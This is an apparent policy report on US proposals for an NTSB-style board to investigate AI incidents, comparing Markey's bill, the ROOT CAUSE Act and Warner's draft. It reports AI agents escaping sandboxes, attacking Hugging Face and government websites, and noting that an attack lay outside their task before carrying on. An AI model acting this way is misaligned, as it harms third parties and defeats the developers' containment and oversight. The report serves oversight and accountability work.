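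On September 25, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI confirmed this, and also confirmed that its models had interfered with Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission sites. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* noted, citing The New York Times, that none of these cases was a breach. OpenAI also disclosed 53 cases of leaked images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. It would not say whether the images showed real people.

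The same day, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity and that its review would take months. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reported that OpenAI generally withheld the third parties' names and left them to decide whether to go public. On September 26, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents.

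That figure is a poor guide to how many investigations a federal body would have to run. It covers incidents as different as sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and agents that wrote prompts for themselves, and most of them may have affected nobody outside the companies. OpenAI's page on these cases, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, still described the July breach as the most severe the company had found. So there is now overwhelming evidence that incidents recur, but little that they are becoming more serious. California's attorney general has since counted 80 incidents involving a "loss of control" at OpenAI, in a lawsuit that the company has yet to answer in court.

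OpenAI might also prevent some repeats on its own. When another of its models escaped a sandbox on September 20, the company paused the model. In *What Also Happened*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought OpenAI had been highly negligent before the July breach, credited it with responding much faster since. But other developers have the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute has documented agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests.

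Congress might base the "clear trigger" that Arnold and Llerena want on OpenAI's criteria for notifying third parties. The company began with cases in which a model may have bypassed a third party's security controls or made an online service harder to reach, and cases in which misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what people intended) had harmed someone else's website. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties under these criteria. A small agency could open a file on that many cases and choose a few for full investigation, but the total may be much higher because OpenAI's review was due to continue for months. A trigger that required injury, as most of California's categories do, would have excluded every incident described above.

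OpenAI was applying the tests to itself, and nobody outside the company could check which cases it had left out. The federal agency would need the power to investigate a borderline case for long enough to decide whether it qualified.

### Are the agents "rogue"?

Some people object to calling an agent "rogue" because the word suggests that it acted on its own account, when a company built it, gave it tools and failed to contain it. In a post that collected some of the more excitable July coverage, including a joke about *The Terminator*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked whether the model had gone rogue at all. Loris Degioanni, the founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it". In his view, much of what looks like independence is an agent filling in gaps that people left in their instructions.

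If that is right, the remedy might be better engineering rather than a federal investigator. There is evidence for this view. In one test, run by the outside company Irregular, someone had mistakenly connected the test environment to the internet, and the target's made-up name happened to match a real domain. The model treated the real website as part of the exercise and attacked it. OpenAI said no sophisticated escape was involved. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that, according to security specialists, agents have long strayed beyond their test environments, but that the labs' inability to see it happening surprised them. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the Hugging Face breach, though he admitted he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

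The objection is right about responsibility. An agent can't be fined or made to pay for its own retraining, and a company that blames one for "going rogue" is like an airline that blames the aeroplane. But bad engineering does not explain everything. The model in Irregular's test acted on the assumption that its target was fake. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on. A better sandbox would have prevented the damage in both cases, but only the second suggests a fault in the model. If that fault goes unnoticed, the developer might deploy the model to customers.

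Telling these cases apart requires an investigation, so the objection supports Arnold and Llerena's argument more than it weakens it. Accident boards spend most of their time on bad engineering and management. The NTSB traced the Alaska Airlines accident to Boeing's training and oversight. Arnold and Llerena likewise wanted someone to examine OpenAI's conduct as well as the technical facts.

The choice of words also affected disclosure in September. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the day after identifying its agents as the source. According to SiliconANGLE, it saw the wiki activity as more of the misalignment already described in its research, and did not announce it. OpenAI argued that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to write one. Later that month it decided that the Hugging Face breach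 had also been a case of misalignment. A company could therefore put similar behaviour by its agents in either category, and that choice determined how soon anyone else heard about it. A law would do better to define its trigger by what an agent did and to whom, regardless of whether the agent was rogue, misaligned or badly contained.

### Mandate and expertise

The premise that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise is deliberately narrow, because several public bodies had some of what an investigation needs. Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement, and Arnold and Llerena noted that several attorneys general were interested. Prosecutors can demand evidence, but they look for violations of the law and have no duty to tell other developers how to prevent a similar breach.

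Australia had no standing investigator, so the government set up a task force to investigate the breach, review AI-related cyber incidents more broadly, consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime, and judge whether the law was still adequate. These are sensible tasks, but OpenAI's engineers will probably speak less freely to an inquiry that may refer their employer to the police. Aviation separates safety investigations from criminal ones for this reason. The government was also investigating why its own security agencies had failed to notice the agent, which an independent board would be better placed to do.

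The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The United States had no equivalent requirement. The duty to report to the AI Office does not extend to informing the public. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when. Depending on the date, European officials may have known about the wiki before the American public did. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had been answering European officials while stonewalling Congress.

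The premise holds for the United States in September 2026, but it doesn't settle where the new powers should go. Congress could give them to an existing body such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the bipartisan bill of June 2026 had already designated to receive accident reports. That would be quicker and cheaper than building a new agency. The main drawback is a loss of independence. OpenAI's agents had interfered with the Commerce Department's website, among others, so the department would have been investigating an incident in which it was a victim. It would face a worse conflict if it had tested and approved the model concerned. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department for much the same reason.

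### Who else wanted independent investigations?

Several researchers and politicians shared Arnold and Llerena's view that voluntary access was too weak, but proposed different remedies. David Krueger, who works on responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have access entirely at OpenAI's discretion and want to stay on good terms with the company. He called for "dozens of properly independent people" with as much time and access as they needed. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared the situation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage and investigators had only days to read the logs.

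Wildeford's comparison is right about the time but somewhat unfair about how much evidence METR saw, since METR estimated that it had seen a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board. Krueger's criticism is more serious because it would apply even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly. METR itself disclosed that concern about being invited back affected some of its judgement calls.

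Neither man asked for a new agency in those remarks. The dozens of people Krueger mentioned could work for a government board, a university or a foundation, as long as someone could make the company let them in.

METR had made a more modest proposal in July. It called for independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth, and to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would have gone well beyond what OpenAI allowed in August, but METR addressed its proposal to the companies and did not ask for a public body to enforce it. It had reason to think they might agree, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given it private information for a May report documenting 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against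 their users' intentions.

Others concentrated on reporting. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, wanted lawmakers to expand existing transparency laws so that the public would hear about the next incident, whichever company caused it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the July breach unprecedented but said he could not be sure, because companies reported such incidents voluntarily. He wanted to make reporting mandatory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained in the same article that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy than a company with thousands of agents (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). His complaint, about the lack of any oversight or licensing, is broader than Arnold and Llerena's, and addressing it would require a regulator.

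In September, there was wide agreement that outsiders should not have to depend on OpenAI's goodwill, but a new federal investigator had much less support than the "experts call" headline implied.

The wiki case supports Johnston's argument more than Arnold and Llerena's. No investigator could have used a subpoena on the wiki activity in June, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whom to ask. Two researchers later found it by looking at public pages, without any access to the company. They could read what the agents had posted, but they could not see the agents' transcripts or find out who at OpenAI knew what, and when. A reporting duty would have brought the case to light sooner, and investigators with the power to compel evidence would have answered the remaining questions. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, pointed out that he and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the July breach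 whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

The wiki also shows a weakness in Arnold and Llerena's design, which would confine each investigation to the incident that triggered it. OpenAI said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and would not have belonged in a report on it. A company could make the same argument to a federal investigator. Yet the wiki was evidence about whether OpenAI had reason to expect trouble, which was one of the questions Arnold and Llerena had asked in July. The NTSB's inquiry into the 2025 collision near Washington drew on years of earlier close calls. The law could let investigators examine earlier events of the same kind while keeping them out of a company's unrelated business.

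### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Aviation accidents usually have causes that investigators know how to recognise, such as metal fatigue, missing bolts or pilots misreading instruments. It is much less clear what would count as the cause of an agent's decision to attack another company. One question METR suggested was whether misbehaviour could be traced to particular parts of a model's training, which is still a research question. Even OpenAI, which had all the evidence, changed its mind between July and September about what kind of event the Hugging Face breach was.

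This difference is real, but it is a reason for modest findings more than for having no investigator. The NTSB states a *probable* cause, and it did so for the door plug without learning who had removed the bolts. An AI investigator would also have an advantage over the NTSB, which cannot repeat a crash with a different pilot. With access to the model, the investigator could run it many times, change one instruction or remove one tool, and count how often it misbehaves. METR had no such access in August. The results would be rates rather than certainties, and they would depend on rebuilding the original conditions faithfully, but they could rule out some explanations.

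A related objection is that aviation has detailed standards for judging what a company did, while AI has few. Boeing had a written procedure for removing parts, and its workers had not followed it. OpenAI says that its industry lacks a standard even for reporting misalignment. An investigator would have to use what is available, such as the company's own safety policies and its rivals' practices. The Cyber Safety Review Board did this with some success when it compared Microsoft with other cloud companies. Such findings might also help standards develop. The NTSB does not work only on mature industries, since its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* includes commercial space among the agency's responsibilities.

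The number of incidents is another problem. The United States has about three aviation accidents or incidents a day, most involving small private aircraft, according to the Arnolt Center's *Fly By*. The NTSB copes by giving most of them little attention. A body facing tens of thousands of AI incidents would have to be far more selective, and it could be accused of avoiding awkward cases, as the Cyber Safety Review Board was. Publishing its selection criteria would help counter that accusation.

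Aviation also shows that a good finding can go unused. In 2013, a near miss occurred where the helicopter and the airliner collided in 2025. A working group studied the near miss and recommended that the FAA move or remove the helicopter route there, but the FAA declined, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Arnold and Llerena's federal body would produce more findings of this quality about AI, but their proposal relies on others to act on them.

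### Secrets and scarce investigators

An AI investigator would handle material that companies guard closely. A frontier developer's training methods are valuable to its competitors, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without paying to develop it. Evidence about a breach may also include unfixed security flaws. In August, Heidy Khlaaf answered the trade-secrets objection by pointing out that outsiders inspect nuclear and aircraft systems. Her argument supports giving investigators access, but does less to show that they could keep what they learned safe. The NTSB's accidental release of recoverable cockpit audio is a reason for doubt.

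The best protection is probably to keep the most sensitive material where it is. METR's investigators read the logs in OpenAI's offices, and a federal investigator could study weights and training data in the same way, taking away only notes and results. Disputes would then mostly be about what to publish. The terms agreed by Apollo Research, a safety group that OpenAI invited in this November, might be a starting point. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions (Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A public body could adopt the same rules but make the final decision on removals itself, as the NTSB does.

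Secrecy also harms the victims. The operators of a hacked website need to know which weakness the agent used. OpenAI passed this on to the Australian government, which closed the portal and moved the data. Other organisations with the same weakness would benefit from hearing about it too, ideally after there was time to fix it.

Finding investigators may be harder than protecting the secrets. Few people can both reconstruct the behaviour of hundreds of agents and judge how a model's training shaped that behaviour, and most of them probably work for AI companies or for the small groups that depend on those companies for access. The August inquiry had three investigators, and Apollo's team for its four-month assessment has six. Assigning Krueger's "dozens" of independent people to a single incident would occupy a large share of the field.

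Arnold and Llerena would let the federal body work with organisations like METR, much as the NTSB works with manufacturers. This would partly meet Krueger's objection, because the access would come from the law and OpenAI could not withdraw it halfway through. But METR would still need OpenAI's cooperation for its other research, and OpenAI could be less cooperative after an unwelcome finding. The federal body could reduce this risk by using partners to gather and explain evidence while its own staff wrote the conclusions. It would need at least a few permanent employees skilled enough to notice when a partner was being too lenient.

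## September to November 2026: two bills for an investigation board

On September 24, 2026, sixteen days after Arnold and Llerena's article appeared, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate cyberattacks by AI agents. On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill for a board that would cover both cyber and AI incidents. Like the NTSB, either board would investigate causes and recommend changes without regulating or punishing anyone. The bills differ mainly in the board's power to get information from unwilling companies and in who would control the board.

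### Markey's bill

Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act follows the structure of the NTSB closely. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. Under a clause quoted in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the board would work independently of regulators and enforcement agencies and would not assign "legal fault or liability". It could subpoena witnesses. According to ExecutiveGov, it could also subpoena other evidence, so that investigators could examine both technical failures and how a company's organisation contributed to an incident. The board would have to publish its findings and recommendations.

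Markey complained that the public was learning about recent attacks "piecemeal" and that companies had little incentive to disclose their own failures. The Australian breach supported his point, since news of it was breaking as he introduced the bill, about six weeks after OpenAI had noticed the breach.

The board could also examine near misses, weaknesses across the AI supply chain, and failures of federal oversight. The power to examine oversight is valuable because the NTSB's criticisms of the FAA are often among its most useful findings. But the board would "coordinate" with the secretary of commerce, and the published summaries do not explain what that involves. It would be harmless if it meant borrowing technical staff from the Commerce Department, but if the board needed the secretary's agreement to open an inquiry, it could hardly investigate the department's own tests of frontier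 models.

The bill would also create a voluntary system through which organisations and individuals could report near misses, with names removed. Letting individuals report is sensible, because OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity on the German wiki for weeks, and a federal system would have given them somewhere else to report it. The wiki activity might not have qualified, though, because the system would cover only events that could have disrupted critical communications or commerce, or exposed sensitive information.

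Few companies would probably use the voluntary reporting system. Wei and Heim suspected that AI developers would behave like the railways, few of which joined NASA's confidential reporting scheme. Another problem with Markey's version is that the body receiving the reports could also issue subpoenas. American pilots, by contrast, send their reports to NASA, which does not investigate crashes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an unusual failure might identify its developer even if the report left out the company's name. Congress could give the reporting system to another agency, or bar the board from opening an investigation based only on a voluntary report.

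### The ROOT CAUSE Act

Luttrell and Torres's bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board would examine significant cyber incidents affecting American organisations, identify their root causes and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. The bill includes rules on membership, conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material.

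A majority of members would have to vote to open an investigation. This would stop a chair from pursuing a personal grievance against a company, but it would also let members avoid an awkward case without explaining why. Outsiders could only guess why the old cyber board had skipped the SolarWinds hack. The new board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, ExecutiveGov reports, so outsiders could see when it had passed over an incident that met them. For the most serious cases, it is still better to follow the NTSB's approach to air accidents, which requires investigations by law, without a vote.

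The published summaries mention rules on access to information but no subpoena power. Sponsors usually advertise such a power, so the bill may well lack it. Under a 2022 law, CISA can already subpoena operators of critical infrastructure, but only those that appear to have suffered an attack and not reported it. That power would be of little use against a developer whose agents had attacked somebody else.

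Luttrell described cyber as "the next phase in the evolution of warfare". That description fits Chinese or Russian hackers, but it is misleading for an AI agent that breaks into a website to finish a task. An investigator looking for an adversary would ask who sent the agent. After the Hugging Face breach, it was more useful to ask about OpenAI's training, test design and response to earlier warnings.

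There are good reasons to put the board in CISA. The agency already has cleared staff, secure premises and working relationships with many victims of hacking, so a board there could start sooner than one built from scratch. The Department of Homeland Security's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) had proposed a permanent board within the department, though not specifically within CISA. The ROOT CAUSE Act came with three other bills, including one under which CISA would pilot a programme to recruit AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies.

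The disadvantage is that the board would sometimes have to investigate CISA's own decisions. CISA issues binding orders to civilian agencies about the security of their networks, and in June it told them to rank software flaws by risk and fix them in that order. If an agent got into a federal system through a flaw that this order had placed low on the list, the board would have to judge the agency that housed it. Another bill in the package would write into law the department's role as the main federal contact for the information technology industry. CISA carries out that role, and it is hard to investigate an industry's accidents while also acting as its partner.

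### Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

A third proposal sounds similar, but its board would only advise. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, produced a draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would have the board work out how to identify models whose abilities pose a serious risk and recommend good practice on matters such as cybersecurity and dangerous employees. The board's members would come from several agencies and from outside government, including experts who work for AI developers. Its listed duties do not include investigating incidents, and the section that creates it gives it no power to demand evidence from a company.

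Warner's draft would have NIST's director run a public database of AI incidents, which is the closest the draft comes to providing for investigations. Companies, public bodies and researchers could voluntarily submit reports. Before adding an incident, the director would have to identify "causal factors", including the AI system itself and how people had deployed, operated or misused it. This is the right list, and it resembles the one that Ezell and colleagues proposed for agents. But the director would have only public reports and voluntary submissions to work from, and would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. Ezell and colleagues could not fully explain the Copilot flaw from public information, and a NIST official with the same information would do no better.

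The draft's definition of a safety incident is broader than California's and worth borrowing. It covers any event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, even if no one has been hurt. Agents that escape a sandbox and break into other companies would probably meet this definition.

Warner's draft would also require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. Like the White House's pre-release tests, this requirement would not have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

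### How the designs compare

The table compares both bills with Arnold and Llerena's proposal. "Not mentioned" means that an item does not appear in the published summaries of the bills or, for the proposal, in the passages that Common Dreams quoted.

| | Arnold and Llerena's proposal | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A new agency or an office in an existing one | A separate body that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA |
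| Independence | Modelled on the NTSB | Presidential appointment, Senate confirmation, five-year terms, a limit of three members from one party | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest; who appoints the members is not mentioned |
| Triggers | A clear trigger, not yet defined | Major cyber incidents, near misses and shared weaknesses | Significant cyber incidents affecting US organisations, if a majority votes to investigate |
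| Power to compel evidence | Documents and testimony | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; subpoenas not mentioned |
| Models and transcripts | Access to the AI systems involved | Subpoenas should reach transcripts; access to models not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Confidentiality | Protection for certain information | Names removed from near-miss reports; trade secrets not mentioned | Rules to protect sensitive material |
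| Use of findings in court | Not mentioned | The board would assign no liability; a ban on using its reports as evidence is not mentioned | The board would assign no liability; summaries differ on the effect of its findings |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Public reports | Published selection criteria; public reports not mentioned |
| Staff | Technical staff, with help from outside specialists | Engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts | Not mentioned, though a separate bill would recruit AI specialists to CISA |
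| Money | Enough to do the work, with no figure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Markey's bill is closer to what the two lawyers asked for, mainly because it includes subpoenas. But a subpoena for documents and testimony may not let the board run a model. After the Hugging Face breach, an investigator might have wanted to give OpenAI's prototype the same task a few hundred times, with one instruction changed, to see how often it attacked something. OpenAI could have replied that it had handed over every document the board requested and that no order required it to turn the prototype back on. Congress should add a power to order supervised tests. The NTSB has an equivalent power to decide how and when to test wreckage.

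Neither summary mentions a duty to preserve evidence. Without one, a developer could lawfully delete its agents' transcripts on schedule while the members were still voting on whether to investigate. The record-keeping duty in Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would be more useful if it were paired with an investigation board, which could use the records.

The wording on liability also needs more care. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the House board's reviews would not assign liability. ExecutiveGov goes further, reporting that no one would face liability based on the board's findings. The difference could be worth a lot of money, because a report that assigns no liability may still be strong evidence in a lawsuit, and Hugging Face's lawyers could show it to a jury. A separate statute keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits. If Congress adopted only the rule against assigning liability,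 AI companies would have good reason to dispute every sentence of a draft report.

The staff listed in Markey's bill are people who investigate hacking. They could reconstruct which systems the agents entered, as Hugging Face did in July with its own staff and some AI agents. To explain why the agents entered those systems, the board would also need people who study how training affects a model's behaviour. The board could hire them because the bill's list is not exhaustive, but it would have to compete with salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither summary mentions a budget.

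Both bills are about cyber incidents, but many serious AI incidents involve no hacking. An agent might delete a shop's live customer records with a password the owner gave it, move a patient's appointment to the following year, or send a pension fund's money to the wrong account. Arnold and Llerena wanted a body to investigate serious AI incidents in general. A cyber board would also have many ordinary hacks to investigate, and a big hack by a foreign government would probably take precedence over a strange one by an agent.

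### Three incidents under the two bills

The real cases below illustrate the effect of these triggers. The judgements about them are provisional because they rest on summaries, and a definition in the final text could change any of them.

| Incident | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face breach | Probably qualifies | Probably qualifies, if a majority votes for it |
| The Australian health spending portal | Doubtful | Probably does not qualify |
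| The failed attempt on the US Department of Education's website | Qualifies if it counts as a near miss | Probably does not qualify |

Whether Markey's bill would cover Hugging Face depends on which summary of the bill is more accurate. Johnson describes a board for agent-led hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so on that description it would have to count as critical infrastructure. Federal law reserves the term for systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A week-long Hugging Face outage would inconvenience many programmers and stop some products from working, but it would not do that much harm to the country.

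According to a broader description from Markey's office, reported by ExecutiveGov, the board would investigate major incidents on federal civilian systems and on non-federal ones, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. The word "particularly" suggests a priority rather than a limit, so a private company's systems would be eligible. The board could also rely on its power to examine the AI supply chain, since much of the industry downloads models from Hugging Face and a corrupted file there could spread widely. The breach therefore probably qualifies, unless the board decides that the damage was too modest for a major incident. Excluding it would be strange, because Johnson presents the bill as a response to agents that escape sandboxes and reach live systems.

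The breach has the kind of victim the ROOT CAUSE Act covers, an organisation based in New York, and an obvious link to AI, but it must also be significant. The 2022 law that gave CISA its subpoena power defines significant incidents as those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. If Luttrell and Torres use the same definition, the best argument would be harm to public confidence, and a majority could reasonably accept it. But without a subpoena, the board might still have to negotiate with OpenAI for the transcripts, as METR did in August.

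The Australian portal is harder to fit into either bill. It belongs to a foreign government, so it is not a US federal system, and it is not vital to the United States. A lawyer could argue that a foreign website is a "non-federal" system under Markey's bill, but courts normally presume that Congress is legislating about events in the United States. The House bill's reference to American organisations seems to exclude the portal, unless the board counted OpenAI as an organisation that the incident affected.

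That would leave a bad gap, because the victim was in Australia but the agent, its transcripts and the people who had set its task were at an American company. Australia had to wait for OpenAI's briefing to understand what had happened. Aviation dealt with this problem long ago. When a Boeing crashes abroad, the country where it crashed normally leads the inquiry, and the NTSB sends a representative because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States. Congress could do something similar by letting the board act whenever the developer or the victim is American and share evidence with foreign investigators.

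The Education Department's website is a federal civilian system, so it easily meets the requirement that Hugging Face has trouble meeting. But the agents failed to get in. Markey's bill covers near misses in which an unauthorised hack was "narrowly averted", so coverage would depend on how close the agents came. The attempt would not qualify if the site's ordinary defences blocked it immediately, but it would if the only obstacle was a setting that somebody had changed the week before. The board would have to do some investigating to establish whether it had the authority to take the case.

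Moran's June bill on incident reporting has a better test for near misses, based on whether luck or an outsider prevented the harm. The department's defences count as an outsider's, so the attempt would qualify if serious harm had been likely. The summaries of the ROOT CAUSE Act do not mention near misses, and a failed attempt is unlikely to count as a significant incident under that Act.

As Johnson describes it, Markey's bill emphasises federal systems, so the board might have clearer grounds to investigate agents that only probed a government website than to investigate 700 agents that attacked a private company. The damage and the agents' behaviour are better reasons to investigate than who owns the computer.

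### How independent could the board be?

The law protects NTSB members from a president who dislikes their findings by giving them fixed terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump nevertheless dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The White House gave no public reason at the time, and Brown sued.

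Markey's bill would provide the fixed terms. The published summaries do not mention whether it limits the reasons for dismissal, and without such a limit, courts have generally allowed members to be dismissed before their terms end. The cap of three members from one party would not help much either, because a president could dismiss the other two and leave their seats empty.

A clause limiting the president's power to dismiss board members might not survive in court. The Supreme Court upheld such a limit for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935, but it has since narrowed that ruling. In 2020 it described the ruling as covering multi-member expert bodies that do not wield substantial executive power, and in May 2025 it let Trump's dismissals of officials at two other agencies take effect while their lawsuits continued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the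 administration then asked the court to overrule the 1935 decision, and most of the justices seemed sympathetic at the hearing in December 2025.

An investigation board has a better claim than most agencies to whatever remains of the 1935 rule, because it would make no rules, bring no prosecutions and decide no disputes. The 1935 decision rested partly on the commission's work carrying out investigations and reporting on them to Congress, and Markey's board would do much the same. The board's power to issue subpoenas weakens this claim a little, since going to court to enforce the law is normally executive work. Congress could leave enforcement to the Justice Department, but then an administration that wanted to protect a company could decline to act.

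Congress could also put the board in the legislative branch, though neither bill does. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is in that branch, and the president cannot dismiss its head. A board there could still investigate and report, but it would be more exposed to quarrels in Congress.

The House bill offers less protection than Markey's. It is unclear from the summaries who would appoint the board's members, but the board would be inside CISA, whose director reports to the homeland security secretary. In January 2025 an acting secretary dismissed all the members of the old cyber board by memo while it was investigating Salt Typhoon. Writing the new board into law would stop a secretary from abolishing it, but not necessarily from replacing everyone on it. CISA's leadership also changes with the administration. In November, Trump nominated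 Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, to run the agency, Nextgov reported.

Warner's draft could let the commerce secretary, a presidential appointee, gain control of the board through a clause on classified information. If the secretary decided that a member should not see such information, that member would have to leave, and the draft does not require the secretary to give a reason. The risk is small for an advisory board, but Congress should not copy the clause into a bill for an investigation board.

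A president can weaken a board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats vacant. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Vacancies could also block the majority vote in the ROOT CAUSE Act. One partial remedy would be to let the permanent staff open certain investigations automatically and secure the evidence, so that vacancies would delay the final report but not prevent the investigation.

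A law can make presidential interference with the board slower and more visible by requiring public reports, published criteria and notice to Congress when a member is dismissed. The regular congressional oversight in the House bill would also help if the relevant committees took an interest. However it is written, though, a law cannot make the board fully independent of the president.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

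Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Lawmakers were trying to add AI provisions to the year-end defence bill, but the ones covered in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concern chip exports to China. Sponsors will therefore probably have to reintroduce the bills in the new Congress. Luttrell did not run for re-election, so the ROOT CAUSE Act will need a new lead sponsor.

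The midterm elections on November 3 improved the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Markey wrote that night about "all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". He sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Targeted News Service, and Democrats will control it from January. Other Democratic senators, including Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, had already shown an interest in investigation boards by asking the homeland security secretary to bring back the old cyber board, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reported.

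But Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster of a bill like Markey's. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives, assuming every member voted. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* noted that Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. An investigation board does not regulate, so a president could accept one without changing that position. But the Trump administration's treatment of the cyber and chemical boards in 2025 suggests it has little liking for such boards.

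The ROOT CAUSE Act would be easier for Trump to sign. It came from a Republican, and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House homeland security committee, said the package it belonged to supported the administration's work on AI security. Its board would also be easier for an administration to control. A reasonable compromise would keep the House bill's name and bipartisan sponsorship and add the subpoena power, public reports and Senate-confirmed members from Markey's bill, but it might lose Republican support.

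On December 2, the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on hacks by AI agents. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before considering new ones. He also doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, since the technology might look entirely different by the time it took effect, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but it is much weaker against an investigation board, which can examine an incident without Congress having predicted it.

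A bigger obstacle may be that most of the people who want Congress to act have put something else at the top of their list. At the same hearing Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had asked Trump for an official inquiry in July, called for tests before release, incident reports to federal regulators, and access for independent evaluators. Several other bills will compete for the same hearings and votes:

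- Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would make developers publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations.
- Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only those state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make companies liable under criminal and civil law when their agents hack others.

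A board would work well with the first two, since someone has to check the reports and frameworks. The Hawley-Murphy bill would be harder to combine with a board. Murphy wants executives to face prison for the damage their products do, and engineers whose bosses might go to prison will want a lawyer present before describing what went wrong. Congress could pass both the bill and a board, but only with clear rules on what prosecutors may take from the board's files. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), so the bill may have as much trouble winning Republican votes as Markey's.

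Congress has also not decided who will be in charge of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. That dispute could delay both bills for months. Meanwhile, Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides are leading a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members, who plan to assess the causes of AI incidents by calling their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. The caucus might build support for a proper board, but it has no investigators, and companies could ignore its calls.

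Some supporters may accept a weak board and strengthen it later. Air accident investigation offers a precedent. Herr told senators in 2024 that the United States first had a body for this work in the 1920s, and that the NTSB took its present form only in the 1970s, after fights over its membership, size and independence. But the cyber board also began weak, on the understanding that Congress would improve it, and the administration dismissed its members before Congress did.

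## Autumn 2026: what Congress, courts, regulators and invited outsiders can establish

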